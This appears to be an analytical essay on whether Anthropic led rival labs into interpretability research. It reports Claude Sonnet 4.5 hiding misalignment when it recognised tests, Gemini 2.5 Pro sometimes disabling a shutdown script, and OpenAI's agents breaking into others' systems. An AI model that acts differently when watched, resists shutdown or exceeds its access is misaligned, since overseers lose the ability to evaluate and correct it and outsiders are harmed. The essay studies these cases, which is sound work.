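- Progress toward complete reverse-engineering, by their own team and others, had disappointed them.
- Most existing techniques struggled with the behavior that now matters, such as long chains of thought and agents working in complex environments.
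- Models had started to show behavior that researchers had previously only been able to speculate about, including scheming and awareness of being tested.
- Powerful AI might be only two to five years away, so work that pays off soon was especially valuable.

Under the new approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the work is making progress.

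The post's leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests because it could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use, and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Despite years of work on them, SAEs did no better than this one subtraction.

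The team could sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of math problems when it learned that it would shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the team read the model's chain of thought, they found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down did, it always complied.

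The turn had critics. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful, and that a 10-year horizon would discourage such work. The team accepted that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do, but they think it already gets too much attention because researchers enjoy it. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that tools meant to monitor a model's thinking by describing it in words can describe thinking that did not occur. Anthropic's researchers found such errors in their own text tool.

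OpenAI's Leo Gao, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers on SAEs and sparse models, defended the older goal of fully understanding neural networks from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes the resulting debate as one between pursuing that goal and doing work tied to measurable safety tasks. In late 2025, the best-known interpretability researchers at Anthropic's two main rivals were arguing for nearly opposite strategies.

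In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that their research had informed probes that Google runs on Gemini to detect misuse. Anthropic moved toward short-term safety work a year after DeepMind did, and it also monitors activations in production.

### Other developers and joint work

Meta's researchers have published some work of this kind. In October 2025, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues traced circuits in a small model from Meta's open Llama family while it solved reasoning problems. They trained a classifier on the shape of those circuits, and it often predicted correctly whether a reasoning step was right. This single paper is not evidence of a program on the scale of DeepMind's.

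Microsoft, xAI and the main Chinese developers are harder to judge, because a company can study its models' internals without publishing anything. Developers can also help interpretability research by opening up their training process. Ai2, an American nonprofit that builds fully open language models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used Ai2's training data and code to predict how training would change a model's behavior, trace unwanted behavior back to individual training examples, and test fixes.

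In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, the nonprofit EleutherAI and elsewhere jointly published *The Circuits Research Landscape*. It reviews the findings from circuit tracing, uses open models to repeat some of Anthropic's work and lists unsolved problems. Researchers at rival companies also comment on each other's drafts. In the post about their change of direction, Nanda and colleagues thank several Anthropic researchers for feedback and compare their own methods with those of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic.

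None of this shows how much each company spends on interpretability. The closest figures to a head count are informal estimates for the whole field, including academics and nonprofits. Wiblin wrote in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds, and Nanda put it at a couple of hundred. Nanda also thought the field was probably too popular compared with other safety research. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked competitors to put more resources into it.

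| Company | Action | Date | What was made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons | May 2023 | Paper, code, explanations |
| OpenAI | Trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 | June 2024 | Paper, code, SAEs for GPT-2, feature browser |
| OpenAI | Trained small sparse models with readable circuits | November 2025 | Paper, code, models |
| OpenAI | Agreed to embed Goodfire's researchers | November 2026 | Outline of terms; findings to follow |
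| Google DeepMind | Released Gemma Scope | July 2024 | More than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Reported negative results for SAEs | March 2025 | Research report |
| Google DeepMind | Turned to pragmatic interpretability | December 2025 | Posts explaining the change |
| Google DeepMind | Released Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | SAEs and circuit tools for Gemma 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Described misuse probes for Gemini | January 2026 | Paper |
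| Meta | Used circuits to check a model's reasoning | October 2025 | Paper |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | Reviewed circuit research | August 2025 | Joint review |

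## Was Anthropic the cause, and was the effect good?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published most of their interpretability research on language models after Anthropic started its own. That order fits Amodei's claim but doesn't prove it. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes the goal as reducing the total risk from AI compared with a world in which Anthropic didn't exist. Nobody can observe that world, so the evidence has to be indirect. If Anthropic influenced its rivals, they should have acted after it did and committed more people, money or computing power than before. Their papers or executives should also credit Anthropic, and no other explanation should fit the facts equally well.

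### What rivals took from Anthropic's papers

The best evidence of influence is in the research itself. In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of tiny networks, and researchers elsewhere took up the problem of superposition. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI cited both of Anthropic's main SAE papers in the paper on their GPT-4 SAE. Later borrowing was more specific. Meta's 2025 study of reasoning used the kind of circuit diagram that Anthropic had introduced seven months earlier. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and which Anthropic designed for making those diagrams.

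Researchers outside Anthropic also developed the SAE method, however. In September 2023, about three weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which found that features from SAEs trained on small open models were easier to interpret than single neurons. Gao and colleagues cite this paper too. Amodei writes that Anthropic discovered the usefulness of SAEs "in parallel with others".

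The two discoveries weren't fully independent, because Cunningham and colleagues built on Anthropic's account of superposition. Anthropic therefore deserves more credit for defining the problem than for the solution, which rivals would probably have found at about the same time anyway.

OpenAI must have started its GPT-4 project before Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, because OpenAI's own paper followed only two weeks later. The project could have been a response to *Towards Monosemanticity*, published eight months before, but OpenAI's researchers also had relevant experience. Gabriel Goh, a co-author of the GPT-4 paper, had published experiments with a related technique in 2016.

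Anthropic also borrowed from its rivals. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, it adapted OpenAI's method of having one AI model explain another's neurons. Its cross-layer transcoders extend a tool that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda described in 2024, when Nanda was at DeepMind.

Amodei's claim is about why a company decided to pay for interpretability research, and citations show only where researchers got their methods.

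### Reputation and recruitment

No rival appears to have said publicly that it took up interpretability to avoid looking irresponsible, but this is weak evidence because few companies would admit to such a motive. Better evidence is that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, the same month that Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude was attracting wide attention. Jan Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", despite the share of computing power OpenAI had promised it. If concern for its reputation had strongly influenced OpenAI, it would have been unlikely to break up the team at that time.

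Anthropic began with expertise from companies it would later claim to influence, which complicates the recruitment story. Chris Olah had done his earlier work at Google and OpenAI, and some of his collaborators stayed at OpenAI. Goh and Nick Cammarata worked with him there on *Zoom In* (2020), an introduction to circuits in image models, and both co-authored OpenAI's 2023 paper on explaining neurons. DeepMind also started early on its own. In 2021, Tom McGrath and colleagues there looked for human chess concepts inside the game-playing system AlphaZero. McGrath later co-founded Goodfire.

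Neel Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic and co-authored some of its first papers on language models before leading DeepMind's interpretability team. He took what he had learned at Anthropic with him. This may be Anthropic's clearest influence on DeepMind, but Amodei describes a different one, in which people who choose Anthropic tell other companies why.

Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Amodei's theory predicts that a company that loses people over safety will invest more in it, but OpenAI closed the team Leike had led. One case can't refute a claim based on private conversations with many recruits. Testimony from a recruiter or research manager at a rival company would be much better evidence, but none has come to light.

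### Commercial rivalry and Goodfire

Anthropic does not appear to have sold interpretability as a product by early December 2026, despite Amodei's warning to competitors in April 2025. It uses the research to find faults in Claude and monitor it, which may make Claude more attractive, but customers don't buy an explanation of Claude's internals. Rivals have so far had little to fear from Anthropic selling interpretability.

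Anthropic also invested in companies that do sell such tools. One was Goodfire, which OpenAI later wanted to buy and then invited in, a result nobody could have planned. Anthropic was one of several investors, so its money may have made little difference. If its money did help Goodfire grow, Anthropic helped create a supplier for its main rival. OpenAI got more interpretability as a result, but it was trying to explain its security breaches, not to win back customers.

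### Other explanations

Scientific interest could account for much of the early work. Olah was studying image models years before anyone sold a chatbot, and many academics study neural networks without competing with Anthropic. Scientific interest is a weaker explanation for large projects such as Gemma Scope, since someone at Google had to approve the computing power. But Google has long funded basic research and may not have needed Anthropic's example.

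*Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's strategy, argues that OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety frameworks may resemble Anthropic's because all three developed under similar regulatory pressure. This explanation is reasonable for the frameworks but fits interpretability less well. OpenAI published its neuron explanations more than two years before California passed SB 53, and that law requires disclosure, not research on models' internals.

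OpenAI's own incidents best explain its recent interest in interpretability because, unlike Anthropic's example, they account for the timing. OpenAI's agents have broken into other people's systems, and it needs to know why, whatever its competitors are doing. Anthropic may have made interpretability look like a promising way to find out, by showing for years that researchers could trace odd behavior to something inside a model.

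DeepMind's change of direction also fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic leads and others follow. Nanda's team announced its turn to practical uses a year before Anthropic's team did. Anthropic may have learned from DeepMind, or both teams may have reacted to the same things, since they gave similar reasons. But DeepMind had taken its main example from Anthropic, and by this stage the two teams were influencing each other.

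### A clearer case: evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei made a promise whose effect on a rival is much easier to trace. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. In the essay announcing the pledge, Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and said the wider plan was meant to encourage a race to the top.

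Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems on the same day, 12 September. Mowshowitz describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge, and the timing and similar terms support that. OpenAI was under other pressure too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's promise also followed public alarm over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Still, the evidence of Anthropic's influence is far stronger here than for interpretability.

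Whether OpenAI kept the promise is disputed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

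OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some of the access is substantial. For instance, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within agreed limits. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees don't normally need approval to talk to their colleagues. On the published terms, OpenAI had not kept that promise by early December, though it could still do so when the pilot ends.

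It is also unclear how much Anthropic influenced OpenAI's pilot. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Anthropic's example may explain Altman's September promise better than it explains OpenAI's November pilot.

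Anthropic's own practice also has limits. It began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions affected them. These terms protect METR's judgment but give Anthropic more control over the published evidence than Nolan's description of the pledge suggests.

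### Looking safer than you are

Even if Anthropic did persuade its rivals to take up interpretability, critics can question whether that was a good thing to compete over. Interpretability research costs little compared with training a leading model, and a company can do it without delaying or withholding any product. The results also make good publicity. Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot altered to keep bringing up the bridge, was easy for the public to enjoy, but few people can judge whether the method behind it would catch a dangerous model. A rival that wants to look responsible could therefore match Anthropic's papers without becoming much safer.

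Publishing research is a partial answer, because it lets specialists find the weaknesses. DeepMind's team published its negative results on SAEs, and Lindsey admitted the limits of Anthropic's monitors. A company interested only in its image would have had little reason to do either. But outsiders can't check most results on the leading companies' models, and the public is more likely to remember a striking demonstration than a specialist's warning about it.

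OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best example of how a company can get credit for a commitment it doesn't keep. OpenAI made a good impression by promising the team a large, specific amount of computing power, and it became public that the team was short of it only when the team's leader left. The team kept publishing papers, so its output wouldn't have revealed the shortage. If companies regularly published figures for staff and computing power, those would be a better test than papers of how seriously they take the research, and would help show whether Amodei's appeal in 2025 had any effect.

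### The race to build stronger models

A more basic complaint is that interpretability research does not affect the race to build more powerful models. A company can double its interpretability team and still start training a more powerful model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei warns about a commercial race that his own company is winning. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

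Some Anthropic staff share the concern. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan reports that several current employees supported him, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

Interpretability research may even help a company justify joining the race. Anthropic's responsible practices attract recruits who strengthen the company, and some of them might otherwise have refused to work for a developer of frontier models. The research may therefore add more to the competition when it works better as advertising.

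Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build it first and the world would lose great benefits. If the race will happen anyway, it is better for the leading companies to be able to look inside their models. He also no longer relies on example alone. He has called on developers to slow down, and in November he proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human direction.

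That reply gives a good reason to want rivals to do interpretability research, but it is a weaker defense of the race to the top. If good examples were enough to control the race, Amodei would not need to ask for legal limits. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier speeds up AI more than its safety work compensates for, and nobody has measured either effect. *Two Anthropics* suggests comparing how quickly capabilities and safety practices spread between companies, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. The comparison is sensible, though the judgment is one writer's reading of the evidence.

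### Can published findings speed up AI?

Interpretability research might also make models more powerful, because someone who understands how a network works may see how to build a better one. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) discusses this risk and concludes that no single rule fits every finding. It recommends that researchers publish widely when a result has little potential to advance capabilities, and otherwise share it first with a small group of people they trust.

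One example holds up fairly well. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", the parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed it last time and predicts "Potter". Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this behavior in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to test state space models, which keep a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every earlier word, as a transformer's attention layers do. Existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could pass the test. A small model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted text better than a transformer of similar size.

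Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, created the better-known Mamba design with Albert Gu in 2023, and they also tested it on an induction task. AI21's Jamba and IBM's Granite 4 models later used Mamba layers alongside attention. A finding from Anthropic's interpretability research helped other people design more efficient models.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic's research helped, because the H3 paper also used a second test, taken from older research on memory, that might have revealed the same weakness on its own. The gain was in efficiency and was probably tiny compared with the effect of larger models and more computing power.

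The risk may grow as the tools improve. Goodfire's work at OpenAI includes debugging training runs, which could make models more capable as well as safer, and Anthropic improved its product by correcting Claude's stray Russian. Anthropic already withholds some information, and told METR that its redactions were meant to remove details that could accelerate other developers. Applying the same caution to interpretability would reduce the risk that Hobbhahn and Chan describe, but it would also give rivals less to copy.
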